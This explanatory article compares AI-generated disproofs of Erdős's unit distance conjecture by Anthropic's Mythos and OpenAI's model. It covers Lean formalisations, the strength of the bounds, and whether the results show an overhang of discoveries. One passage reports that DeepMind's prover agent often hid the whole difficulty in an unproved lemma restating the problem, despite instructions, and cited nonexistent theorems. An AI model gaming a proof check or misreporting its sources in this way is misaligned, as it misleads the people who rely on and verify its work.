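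The proof adjoins the square roots of the first g primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and m is the product of the first t primes that leave remainder 1. The two lists can't overlap, so none of the primes in m ramifies. The proof uses ideals instead of sublattices, and at least 2^(tD/4) ideals have the property that the product of the ideal and its mirror image is the ideal of all multiples of m. By the pigeonhole principle, at least a fraction 1/h of these ideals lie in the same class of the class group, where h is the class number, and they give numbers z for which z z̄ is a unit.

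This unit can vary from one z to the next, so a second pigeonhole step is necessary. Multiplying z by a real unit ε multiplies z z̄ by ε², and the real units fall into at most 2^(D/2) classes modulo such squares. Keeping only the z in the most common class and multiplying each by a suitable real unit makes z z̄ the same for all of them. This second step reduces the number of z by a factor of at most 2^(D/2), which is negligible compared with 2^(tD/4). The first step reduces it by a factor of h, whose logarithm is at most of order D · g log g, the same as the loss in Tao's version.

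The class number plays the opposite role in the norm-one proof, where a large one does no harm. The two Mythos arguments also build their vectors differently, one from units and the other from splitting primes. Morrison's check of the one-page proof therefore does not support the proof in the 13-page PDF, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*.

Lean has checked that for every C > 0 and every N there are a number n ≥ N and a set of n points in the plane with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. This is the exact negation of the uniform-constant form. Counting each pair once or twice makes no difference, because a slightly larger C absorbs the factor of 2. The theorem does not cover Tao's bound with log log log n or a fixed-power gain. Morrison posed the fixed-power gain as a separate challenge for AI systems, and plby has published it in Lean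 in *Erdos90*, using OpenAI's construction.

The proof uses three axioms. Propositional extensionality means that two statements are equal if each implies the other. The axiom of choice allows one to choose an element from any nonempty collection. Quotient soundness means that related elements become equal in the quotient by an equivalence relation. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses all three, so the proof assumes nothing special about number fields or points in the plane.

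Most of the number theory, including the bounds on class numbers and discriminants, comes from a shared library called TauCeti. The only result from analysis is a form of the prime number theorem, which shows that the primes in each list grow no faster than a power of their position. This is enough because even if the primes in m were as large as t^5, the gain would shrink by a constant factor, and a larger g would make up for it.

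Morrison completed the formalisation in one working day, with a single Claude Code session directing Claude, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex. The "elementary inputs" probably helped a great deal, because they let the systems build the number theory that Lean's main library lacked. Within a week Morrison had moved the reusable parts into TauCeti.

### What the comparator adds

To be sure the checked theorem means what it appears to mean, a sceptical reader would have to follow every definition its statement depends on, through a project written largely by AI.

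*erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a second project of Morrison's, reduces this to reading one short file. The file defines the number of unit distances, takes its other definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and states the theorem with the proof left blank. A program called comparator then rebuilds this file and the full project in a sandbox and checks that the two statements agree. It also checks the axioms and reruns the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each logical step. A reader satisfied that the short file expresses the theorem can ignore the rest of the code.

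Morrison calls this independent verification. The check is independent of the proof code, though the same person set up both projects. Anyone with a Linux computer can repeat it with one command. Palomar, a public registry of formal proofs, also runs the comparison itself. Its entry, whose number corresponds to 8 August 2026, lets people read the statement without installing Lean.

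## How strong the Mythos result is beside OpenAI's

OpenAI's proof follows much the same outline as the one-page proof, but OpenAI's model chose its primes once and then let only the degree grow. The proof therefore adds a fixed amount to the exponent of n, while the amount added in both Mythos theorems tends to 0 as n grows.

### How OpenAI's proof gets a fixed power

Let L be a number field of degree f with only real embeddings, let K = L(i), and let q₁, …, q_t be distinct primes congruent to 1 mod 4 that split completely in L. Each of these primes splits into f prime ideals in L, and each of those ideals splits into two complex-conjugate prime ideals in K, so K has tf conjugate pairs. Choosing one ideal from each pair and multiplying them gives 2^(tf) different ideals. If the class number of K is at most H^f, some ideal class contains at least (2^t/H)^f of these products.

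If we fix one ideal in that class, the ratio of any other to it is generated by a number α in K, and u = α/ᾱ has length 1, just as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 does. Different ideals give different u. Because L has only real embeddings, u has absolute value 1 in every embedding of K, so adding u moves a point by exactly one unit in all f complex coordinates. A window of fixed radius R therefore works for every degree. The denominators are also bounded, because Q²u is an algebraic integer, where Q is the product of the t primes.

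The point set comes from the numbers in K that become integers when multiplied by Q². The proof shifts this lattice to a favourable position, keeps the points in the window and projects them to the plane. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that n is at most (4RQ²)^(2f) and that there are at least ½ · (ρ · 2^t/H)^f unit distances per point. Here ρ accounts for the loss at the edge of the window and is close to 1 when R is large. Both quantities are exponential in f, so f cancels from the gain in the exponent, which is about

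log(ρ · 2^t/H) / (2 log(4RQ²)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the degree by 1 multiplies the number of points by 10^20 and the number of neighbours per point by 1.6. Since 1.6 is about 10^0.2, the gain is 0.2/20 = 0.01, whether the degree is 100 or a billion.

All this requires 2^t to exceed H in fields of ever higher degree. A class-field tower keeps H fixed, but a prime that splits completely in one field of the tower may not split completely in the next. OpenAI's model dealt with this by using the tower's group of symmetries, which can be described by generators and the relations between them. Golod and Shafarevich showed that a finite group of this type with r generators needs more than r²/4 relations. Making a prime ideal split completely at every level adds one relation, so the tower remains infinite as long as the total stays below r²/4.

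The model built a cubic field from ℓ primes congruent to 1 mod 3. The group of the tower over this field has r ≥ ℓ − 1 generators and only a few more relations than generators. The model then made about r²/100 further primes split. Each breaks into three ideals in the cubic field, so this adds about 3r²/100 relations, well within the limit. The number t of split primes grows like ℓ², while log H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so 2^t is larger than H for some ℓ. From then on, ℓ, t and the primes stay fixed.

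Alon and colleagues found this part unnecessarily subtle and used only one split prime, 101, in a tower whose fields ramify only at primes from 3 to 17. From each mirror-image pair P and P̄ they form the k + 1 products P^j · P̄^(k−j), so k + 1 replaces 2^t. With k about 7.6 · 10^17, the gain is 6 · 10^(−38). It is this small partly because their k is barely large enough to make it positive. With a k 2.7 times as large, their formula gives about 3 · 10^(−20).

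OpenAI's argument is also available in Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) announced a 33,087-line version on 28 May, eight days after the disproof became public. The company's AI prover initially assumed around 30 results, then reduced them to two, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard found errors in how the prover's first attempt stated the assumed theorems, and the prover corrected the errors in a second round.

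### From 10^(−38) to 0.0358

Sawin raised the gain to 0.014114 mainly by using smaller primes. OpenAI's proof needs primes that split completely, and the smallest of these tend to be very large when many primes ramify. Sawin allowed primes that split only halfway, as the one-page proof does, which let him use 22 primes between 2 and 179. He also took powers of the prime ideals and replaced the class number with a smaller quantity, the class number of K divided by that of L. The gain is then about 3.88/275.06.

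He had tuned his choices only lightly, and other people began improving them almost at once. The argument depends on a finite list of data: the primes that ramify, the primes that supply the vectors, the powers of these, and the radius R. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) treats choosing these data as an integer optimisation problem. On 21 May the user mlewko posted an exponent of 1.03184 on the forum of Bloom's website, using 74 ramified primes and 1,082 others that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had selected.

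Changes to the proof itself raised the exponent further. The web page *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists several by Naslund, also made with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which brought it to 1.03583 around 25 May. The last of these changes replaced a packing estimate for the number of points with one based on the volume of a lattice cell. Tao still gave 0.03583 as the best known gain in his July post on What's new.

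The upper bound of order n^(4/3) allows a gain of 1/3, about nine times as much. Sawin also calculated that his combination of lattices and the pigeonhole principle cannot give an exponent above 1.243, even if the class number causes no loss, so raising the lower bound's exponent to 4/3 would require another idea.

These results produce good point sets for infinitely many n, but not necessarily for all n. Tseng's variant, on the same list, has a slightly lower exponent, 1.03159, but covers every sufficiently large n. The norm-one theorem holds only along a sequence that *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* calls sparse.

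### The bounds side by side

The table compares how far each lower bound raises the exponent above 1. For illustration, it sets every unknown constant to 1 and log n to 10^6, so n has about 434,000 digits. Then log log n is 13.8 and log log log n is 2.63.

| Construction | Lower bound for u(n) | Extra exponent at log n = 10^6, constant 1 | Constant from the proof | Form refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
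| Erdős's grid | n^(1 + c/log log n) | 0.072 | 0.69 | neither |
| Norm-one proof as published | n^(1 + c · log log log n/log log n) | 0.19 | 1/16 | uniform-constant |
| One-page proof in Lean | n^(1 + C/log log n) for every C | 0.072 · C | any C | uniform-constant |
| Multiquadratic proof, optimised | n^(1 + c/log log log n) | 0.38 | 0.35 | uniform-constant |
| OpenAI's proof | n^(1 + δ) | δ, the same for all n | 0.0358 after later work | both |

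The third column shows only how quickly the expressions shrink. The constants cannot really all be 1, because 0.38 exceeds the upper bound of 1/3. With the constants in the fourth column, the entries become 0.050 for the grid, 0.012 for the norm-one proof and 0.13 for the optimised multiquadratic proof.

These figures are still too favorable to the Mythos proofs, because they leave out losses that are negligible only for much larger n. With the losses included, the norm-one bound overtakes Erdős's grid only when n has more than 10^(10^74) digits. Sawin's exponent overtakes the grid when n has roughly 10^21 digits, and Naslund's when n has roughly 10^8. So for n with 434,000 digits, Erdős's 1946 grid is still ahead of OpenAI's construction.

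Mathematicians usually care about what happens as n tends to infinity, and in that limit the order of the rows is clear. The norm-one gain is larger than Erdős's by a factor of about log log log n, which tends to infinity, but so slowly that it stays below 10 for any n that could arise in practice. The optimised multiquadratic gain shrinks far more slowly than either, and OpenAI's does not shrink at all.

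### What counts as solving the problem

Whether Mythos "solves" the problem depends on which of Erdős's two conjectures is meant. Both Mythos proofs completely refute the uniform-constant form, which is the form Google DeepMind uses to state problem 90.

The Mythos theorem also answers the question OpenAI gave its own model. OpenAI's announcement used the o(1) form, but in the prompt, which an AI had written, the question was whether u(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. A negative answer required proving exactly the theorem that Lean has checked for the one-page proof. Under the prompt's rules, partial progress did not count, but the Mythos theorem would have been a full solution. OpenAI's model proved more than the question required, and it deduced the requested statement from the fixed power in the last lines of its answer.

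The case for the o(1) form is that mathematicians cared about it more. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for an upper bound of n^(1+o(1)). Tao writes that Erdős "famously asked" about this bound, and Alon and colleagues describe the conjecture in the same way. The page *Erdős unit distance exponent* tracks only the limiting exponent, which stays at 1 when the gain tends to 0. Its June version did not list Mythos among the lower bounds.

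Had the Mythos theorem come first, mathematicians would have had to give up the idea that Erdős's grid is essentially optimal. Most would probably have gone on believing that u(n) is n^(1+o(1)), since nothing in the theorem contradicts it. (With M held fixed, the lemmas of the norm-one proof do contradict it, but the document does not draw that conclusion.)

Daniel Litt, who judged the Mythos result "a bit worse", was well placed to compare the two because he co-wrote the companion paper on OpenAI's proof with eight others. The Decoder quotes only those three words and gives no reason for his judgement. If he meant the theorems, "a bit" understates the gap, because for large enough n, OpenAI's number of unit distances per point exceeds even the millionth power of the number in the norm-one theorem. If he meant the methods, the phrase seems about right, since all of these proofs project a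 high-dimensional lattice to the plane and look for many vectors of length 1.

The Decoder reports that Mythos also found OpenAI's solution. If so, the difference in strength would mostly reflect Anthropic's choice of which proof to release rather than the model's ability. So far, the only evidence that Mythos found it comes from statements by Anthropic's staff.

The two public Mythos proofs together contain most of the ingredients, which makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it. Adding towers to the multiquadratic construction would give OpenAI's full result, but only if the chosen primes keep splitting, at least partly, all the way up the tower. This happens automatically in multiquadratic fields, and the norm-one proof doesn't need it. OpenAI's model kept the primes splitting by adding relations to the group, a step that neither public Mythos proof contains.

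### More primes or a higher degree

In his post, Tao orders Erdős's grid, the multiquadratic proof and OpenAI's proof by two quantities, the number t of primes and the degree D of the field. The grid keeps D at 2 while t grows, OpenAI's proof keeps the primes fixed while D grows, and in the multiquadratic proof both t and D grow.

This ordering explains most of the table. Tao roughly calculates that the gain is of order 1/log T, where T is the typical size of the primes and is not much larger than t, the number of primes. So the gain depends on how many primes the construction uses for a given n. Erdős's grid uses about log n/log log n primes, so log T is about log log n. The optimised multiquadratic proof uses about log log n primes, so log T is about log log log n. OpenAI's proof uses the same primes for every n, so log T is constant.

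In Pohoata's terms, Erdős's method is horizontal amplification and OpenAI's is vertical. Horizontal amplification alone cannot give a fixed power, because a number of size N has at most about log N/log log N different prime factors. Vertical amplification avoids this limit because one prime can split into as many prime ideals as the degree of the number field.

*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) gives a simpler example of why a constant advantage in each dimension is enough. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 different sums of pairs of elements and 25 different differences. The set of all lists of d elements from it has 26^d sums and 25^d differences. For every d, 26^d is about (25^d)^1.012, so sums outnumber differences by the same fixed power in arbitrarily large sets.

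In the unit distance problem, number fields of high degree take the place of the lists. If the root discriminant stays fixed, the loss per dimension is constant, and a large enough constant gain outweighs it. In multiquadratic fields the loss per dimension keeps growing, so the multiquadratic proof needs more and more primes to compensate, and this is why it loses the fixed power.

The norm-one proof falls outside Tao's ordering because its vectors do not come from primes. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) gives a broader description that does fit, in which a local gain is amplified over many coordinates and units are one possible source of the gain. In the norm-one proof, the window size M corresponds to the number of primes. Setting M = d² lets both the window and the degree grow, as the number of primes and the degree do in the multiquadratic proof. If M were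 fixed, only the degree would grow, and the proof would be purely vertical.

Later authors have mostly used the vertical version. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used it against the sum-product conjecture, and Pohoata used it against a conjecture of Elekes about how few values a polynomial can take on a finite set. In November, *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) applied it to harmonic analysis, again with fields of growing degree and fixed root discriminant. These problems require a fixed power, which square roots of primes do not provide.

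### In what sense the Mythos proofs are simpler

By length, only the one-page proof is simpler than OpenAI's. The original answer from OpenAI's model, reprinted in the company's paper, is less than three pages long, while the norm-one document is 13. But page counts mostly reflect how much a writer takes for granted. OpenAI's model cites the theorems of Chebotarev and Shafarevich in passing, while the norm-one document has a page and a half on a volume that, according to the document, a reader could estimate crudely.

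Prerequisites are a better measure, and the norm-one proof's are about as demanding as those of OpenAI's proof. Both proofs rely on an infinite class-field tower. No primes have to split in the norm-one proof's tower, so the standard Golod–Shafarevich criterion is enough. But the norm-one proof also needs the class number formula and the bounds of Louboutin and Zimmert, none of which OpenAI's proof uses.

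The multiquadratic proof needs less background than OpenAI's. Its fields are explicit, and a reader who knows Minkowski's theorem and arithmetic modulo a prime can follow Tao's version. The Lean formalizations also suggest that it needs less. Morrison's version in *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* assumes no unproved theorem, whereas Logical Intelligence had to assume two theorems about towers. This comparison is only rough because the two projects used different AI systems and libraries.

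The reader gives up the fixed power in exchange, and OpenAI's proof has also become easier since May. The version by Alon and colleagues uses a single split prime, keeps the full strength, and fits into a few pages. Pohoata has announced a further counterexample with Lee and Zhu, which he describes as simpler and more robust. In their sets of n points, one distance occurs at least n^(1+c) times, and every subset of at least n^(1−c) points contains an isosceles triangle.

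It is much less certain whether the Mythos proofs were easier to find. Tao imagines a different history in which someone discovers the multiquadratic construction first, as a natural modification of Erdős's grid, and later strengthens it with towers. Adjoining square roots of primes is the most obvious way to build a field of high degree, yet nobody published such a construction in eighty years. Alon and colleagues single out the growing degree as a novel ingredient of OpenAI's argument. Both Mythos proofs also depend on it, though they avoid the technical work that follows.

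Units may even be the less attractive approach. The reasoning OpenAI released includes an early observation that units do not automatically have absolute value 1, and that requiring this could remove most of them. The norm-one proof avoids this difficulty with a neat but hardly obvious choice of fields.

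## Does the result show an overhang of discoveries?

Douglas's phrase "serious overhang in discoveries" implies that existing models could produce many results if asked, or at least a few important ones, so a single overlooked result would not justify it. The number of such results depends on what counts as asking. Models could produce more of them in a long run that costs $300 than in reply to one typed question, and more still in a $100,000 search with many prompts.

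Douglas did not spell out an argument, but to get from the Mythos runs to an overhang one needs something like this:

1. The model existed before anyone had disproved the conjecture.
2. Once asked, it solved the problem within hours.
3. The problem was not unusually well suited to it.
4. So existing models could solve many other open problems too.

### A model that was already there

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February. If the runs used that model, the company may have been able to produce the disproof for up to twelve weeks before OpenAI's announcement without anyone there knowing it.

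Twelve weeks is not long, and every new model can do things that its users haven't tried yet. An overhang would matter more if it also existed in models that the public was using, and there is some evidence that it did. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint, soon after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Douglas was wrong to credit "5.5" with the original disproof, but the public model was evidently not far from finding it. But Ma could choose the hint after reading the answer. Someone without the answer would have had to guess the hint, and most guesses would have been useless.

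Someone may already have tried the problem on an existing model. It carried a $500 prize, and hobbyists had been feeding batches of Erdős problems to chatbots since December 2025. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 353 Erdős statements then available in its Lean collection. The collection has an entry for the unit distance problem, which is not among the nine statements the agent resolved. If the entry was there at the time of the run, the agent tried the problem and failed.

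### How much it helps to know the answer exists

Several copies of a strong model working in parallel could plausibly solve the problem in a few hours. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's model solved it about half the time with the largest budget in OpenAI's chart, so a handful of attempts would usually have been enough. But Anthropic's staff knew that a solution existed and that the conjecture was false, which nobody knows about a problem that is still open.

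Describing a problem as open can make a difference to the model as well as to people. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, worked through Bloom's catalogue with GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was open. They got better results when they worded the prompt to make the problem seem easier than it was. By 4 January 2026, they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others.

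Their trick also answers much of the objection, because anyone can tell a model that an open problem has a known solution, even if it doesn't. Anthropic also knew that the answer was negative, but that only roughly halves the number of runs needed, since a tester who doesn't know can ask for a proof in one run and a disproof in another.

Knowing which problem to try is much more valuable. Suppose a model can solve one open problem in fifty. A tester who knows which problem that is needs one successful run, while a tester who doesn't has to make about a hundred runs, two for each problem, and then find the one correct argument among a hundred that are all stated confidently. A large company can easily afford the computing, but the larger searches show that finding the correct argument is harder.

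### A problem that suited AI

The unit distance problem was unusually favourable to a language model. In the companion paper, as quoted by Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom gave four conditions a human solver would have had to meet. The person had to spend serious time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction to general number fields and know enough class field theory to carry it out. Few people in combinatorial geometry know class field theory, and the people who know it had little reason to work on this problem.

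A model has been trained on both literatures and can try approaches that a mathematician might avoid for fear of wasting a week. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it, because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes him as saying that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". Tim Gowers first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed major new ideas, while the disproof extended Erdős's own construction with known tools.

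Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's mathematical successes into two kinds, counterexamples to statements people were trying to prove and known techniques applied where experts had not thought to use them. The unit distance result is both. The essay calls such results low-hanging fruit and says that an expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for this counterexample would probably have found it.

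This objection narrows the claim of an overhang but doesn't refute it. Douglas was talking about exactly this kind of result, one that known tools could reach but nobody had pursued. If the essay is right about the expert, the disproof had been within reach of human mathematicians too, perhaps for decades. Because the problem suited the model, we should expect similar success only on problems that a long search through existing techniques can settle. There may be thousands of these, but we can't tell how many from the unit distance problem.

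The models can also find proofs, not only counterexamples. The nine statements that DeepMind's agent resolved include two that it proved. One is about sets in which all sums of two elements are different, and the other is that the gaps between successive van der Waerden numbers tend to infinity. The k-th van der Waerden number is the length at which a row of consecutive integers, each given one of two colours, must contain k equally spaced integers of the same colour. Both proofs use fairly short combinatorial arguments, though, and neither requires a new theory.

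### Why not run Mythos on thousands of problems?

If there is a serious overhang of discoveries, the obvious next step is to collect them. When asked why Anthropic did not simply run Mythos on thousands of open problems, Alpöge spoke of drowning in wrong proofs.

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to go through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *LeanMarathon* adds that only 6.5 percent of the 200 candidate solutions the team graded were "meaningfully correct". That is 13, which matches the four new solutions plus the nine old ones. On these figures, the graders judged about 50 candidates for each new solution.

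Rediscoveries also cause trouble. Barreto and Price announced a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published one in 1977. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions that problem 397 was a question on the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked and that no human has read or will read.

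A proof checker such as Lean requires everything to be written formally, and it rejects wrong proofs but doesn't stop models from producing them. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed runs, they found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on theorems that it attributed to the literature but that didn't exist.

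Other researchers have since done roughly what the question to Alpöge suggested. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts open problems from recent papers and runs a model on each without human guidance. The system made about 3,800 attempts. Its screening left 485 promising outputs for people to assess, and the team estimates that 214 of them solve the problem. Searching thousands of problems is therefore feasible, and screening can reduce the reading to about one output in eight. Nobody systematically reviewed the other outputs, so the screening may also have discarded correct proofs. Alpöge's worry explains why collecting discoveries is slow, but it is not evidence that there are few of them.

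### The sum-product test

In June 2026 Alpöge tried a second problem, the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers, which Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov had just disproved. A finite set of numbers can easily have few different sums or few different products of pairs. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 have only 199 different sums but 2,906 different products. The first hundred powers of 2, starting with 1, have only 199 products but 5,050 sums. Erdős expected at least one of the two counts to be close to N² for every large set of N numbers, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N.

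To keep both counts low, Bloom and colleagues start from an older example of Balog and Wooley, which multiplies each element of a short geometric progression by each number in an interval. Among ordinary numbers this saves only a logarithmic factor, because a geometric progression is sparse. In a number field of high degree d with only real embeddings, the progression can be replaced by units, which are far more numerous.

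The construction uses two boxes, P and G. P consists of the integers of the field whose images all lie close to a large number X. G consists of the units whose images all have absolute values with logarithms between −Y and Y. The set A contains every product of a unit from G and an integer from P.

A product of two elements of A is a product of two units times a product of two integers. The products of two units lie in a box twice as wide, so there are at most C^d · |G| of them, for some constant C. There are at most |P|² products of two integers. The number of different products is therefore at most C^d · |G| · |P|², which equals |A|² · C^d/|G|. Since |G| is at least about (cY)^d for another constant c, a large enough fixed Y makes the number of products smaller than |A|² by a factor of at least 2^d.

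The sums are integers of the field whose images are at most of order X · e^Y, so there are at most about (C′e^Y)^d · |A| of them. For fixed Y, a large enough fixed X makes the factor (C′e^Y)^d a small power of |A|. As d grows in a tower of fields with bounded root discriminant, this gives arbitrarily large sets A for which both counts are smaller than |A|² by a fixed power of |A|.

This calculation assumes that |A| = |G| · |P|, which requires different pairs to give different products. If u₁p₁ = u₂p₂, then p₁/p₂ is a unit whose images are all close to 1. Suppose a unit u, other than 1 and −1, has all its images between 0.618 and 1.618 in absolute value. Then (u − 1/u)² is a nonzero algebraic integer whose images all lie between 0 and 1. This is impossible because the product of those images must be a whole number. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested this short argument, which replaced a harder theorem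 of Schinzel's. The four mathematicians describe the rest of the proof, including all its main ideas, as almost entirely human work.

Their paper was public when Alpöge ran the test, so a fair run again needed a model with no web access and with training data that ended before the paper appeared. Alpöge took precautions against a leak, though outsiders again have only Anthropic's word for them. The choice of model matters here too, because "Claude" in June could mean a newer model than the one in the unit distance runs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June (Willison, 2026).

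Anthropic's record of Claude's work, *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, has the same broad design, with a box of integers and a box of units in fields with only real embeddings, but the estimates differ. Bloom and colleagues leave most constants unspecified and bound the number of units by showing that they lie a minimum distance apart. Claude's version has explicit constants and includes the covering argument described earlier, which works for any lattice, so it doesn't matter how close together the units are.

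The explicit numbers also account for the size of the unit box. With a regulator of at most e^(6d), a box of size T contains at least about (T/e⁶)^d units, and doubling the box loses at most a factor of 5^d. The gain from the units exceeds this loss when T is larger than 5e⁶, or about 2,017, which is close to the document's value of about 2,000.

The two constructions are so alike that the finished proof is weaker evidence against a leak than the norm-one proof was. But the likeness can also be explained without a leak. Anthropic already had the norm-one proof in May, and that proof combines integers with units in a tower, so a Claude model had put together most of the ingredients before anyone asked it about sums and products.

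A second success makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, and it shows that Claude could use these ideas on a problem with a different statement. It doesn't show how often Claude would solve a problem chosen without knowing whether it had a solution, because Alpöge again chose one with a known solution. The two problems also aren't independent. OpenAI's disproof had prompted Bloom and colleagues to reconsider the sum-product conjecture, and both problems can be solved using number fields of growing degree.

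Erdős was mainly interested in the sum-product conjecture for whole numbers, where this construction doesn't apply and the question is still open. That version is one of 68 problems that the research group Epoch AI gave to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in the summer of 2026. None of the models settled it. The whole-number version may be true and much harder, so this is not a proper control, but it still illustrates how different the results can look when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

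### What the older models have done on open problems

The overhang claim is easier to judge from problems that were still open when people gave them to a model. A result counts as evidence only if the model existed in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, and GPT-5.5 meet that condition. Claude Opus 4.8 only just qualifies, as it came out two days after Douglas's post.

The highest success rates come from obscure problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of at most $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent and GPT-5.5 resolved 26 percent. DeepMind's more elaborate agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, had earlier resolved 9 percent of the same conjectures.

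Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved, not counting failed attempts. If every failed attempt reached the $50 limit, the whole test cost about $19,000, or close to $130 per solution, which is still very cheap for a theorem nobody had proved.

Few people were probably interested in most of these theorems. For 47 percent of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the whole set. DeepMind also excluded famous problems from its selection. Some Lean statements may not express the intended conjecture, and such errors tend to make the problem easier.

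Bolzano's problems come from research papers, so at least the papers' authors cared about them. Zámečník and colleagues estimate that the system, using GPT-5.5, solved about 90 of 1,600 problems from new papers in combinatorics and algorithms. On 420 problems from papers accepted to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, they report four solutions that the papers' authors confirmed, though for two of these the authors checked only the main idea. One of the four is an algorithm that uses very little memory to detect a hidden pattern in a network. Another is a polynomial with rational coefficients whose only solution is irrational.

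Erdős problems lie in between, because the catalogue mixes famous questions with forgotten ones. DeepMind's agent resolved nine of 353 statements for a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost $300, including the failures, each success cost nearly $12,000. The count of nine is also a little generous. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which four are unambiguously resolved and two remain open.

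The same paper comes closest to directly testing the overhang claim at the top of the scale. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures on Epoch AI's list in advance, as the most interesting and apparently difficult still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and GPT-5.5 solved none.

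| Model | Open problems | Number | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Adamczewski | integer sequences | 492 | 147 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, Adamczewski | integer sequences | 492 | about 128 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Tsoukalas and colleagues | integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, Zámečník and colleagues | new combinatorics and algorithms papers | 1,600 | about 90 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Tsoukalas and colleagues | Erdős statements in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
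| GPT-5.5, Zámečník and colleagues | STOC 2026 papers | 420 | 4 confirmed | 1% |
| GPT-5.5, Adamczewski and Bloom | leading Erdős problems | 68 | 0 | 0% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the budgets, software and standards of checking differ. But the success rate falls steeply as the problems become better known. There clearly was an overhang of hundreds of small results and some respectable ones in May 2026. A famous conjecture like Erdős's seems to have been an exception.

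The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that succeeds 4 percent of the time has about a 6 percent chance of solving nothing in 68 attempts. The list was also drawn in August, after people and AI systems had already solved the unit distance problem and others in the catalogue, so a list drawn in April would have been easier.

The requirement to write the proof in Lean matters most. A model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it within the budget gets no credit. OpenAI's disproof depends on number theory that Lean's main library lacks, so GPT-5.5 could have found the disproof under these rules and still scored zero.

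Mythos Preview itself has made at least one later discovery. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced in late July that it had used the model to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods. The company spent $100,000 on tokens and reminded the model in one prompt that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". This is a real result from a model that had been in use for months, so it is a better example of overhang than the unit distance proof. But given the expense and the effort to make the model aim higher, it looks more like a research project than a question nobody had thought to ask.

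Better software can also let an old model do more. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple loop that lets it edit a Lean file, read the errors and try again. On 100 conjectures with known solutions, it had 66 successes with a limit of $25 per problem, matching a DeepMind agent that had a limit of $100. With a limit of $150, it reached 73. So some of an old model's overhang may stay hidden until someone builds the right tools.

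### Results that needed newer models

Many of the most impressive results since May come from models that were still in development, or did not exist, when Douglas wrote. On 1 August OpenAI published ten advances by an internal version of Astra, its next major model, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison notes that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were 90, the cost per advance, including the failures, would be ten times as high.

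In July Alpöge presented Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a well-known problem in algebra. Willison reports that in November Alpöge announced a proof, found and formalised with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers. Schneier on Security mentions that Anthropic had published Claude's earlier attempt at the problem in August. So people had asked a model about the Riemann hypothesis months before one could help prove it, which is the opposite of an overhang.

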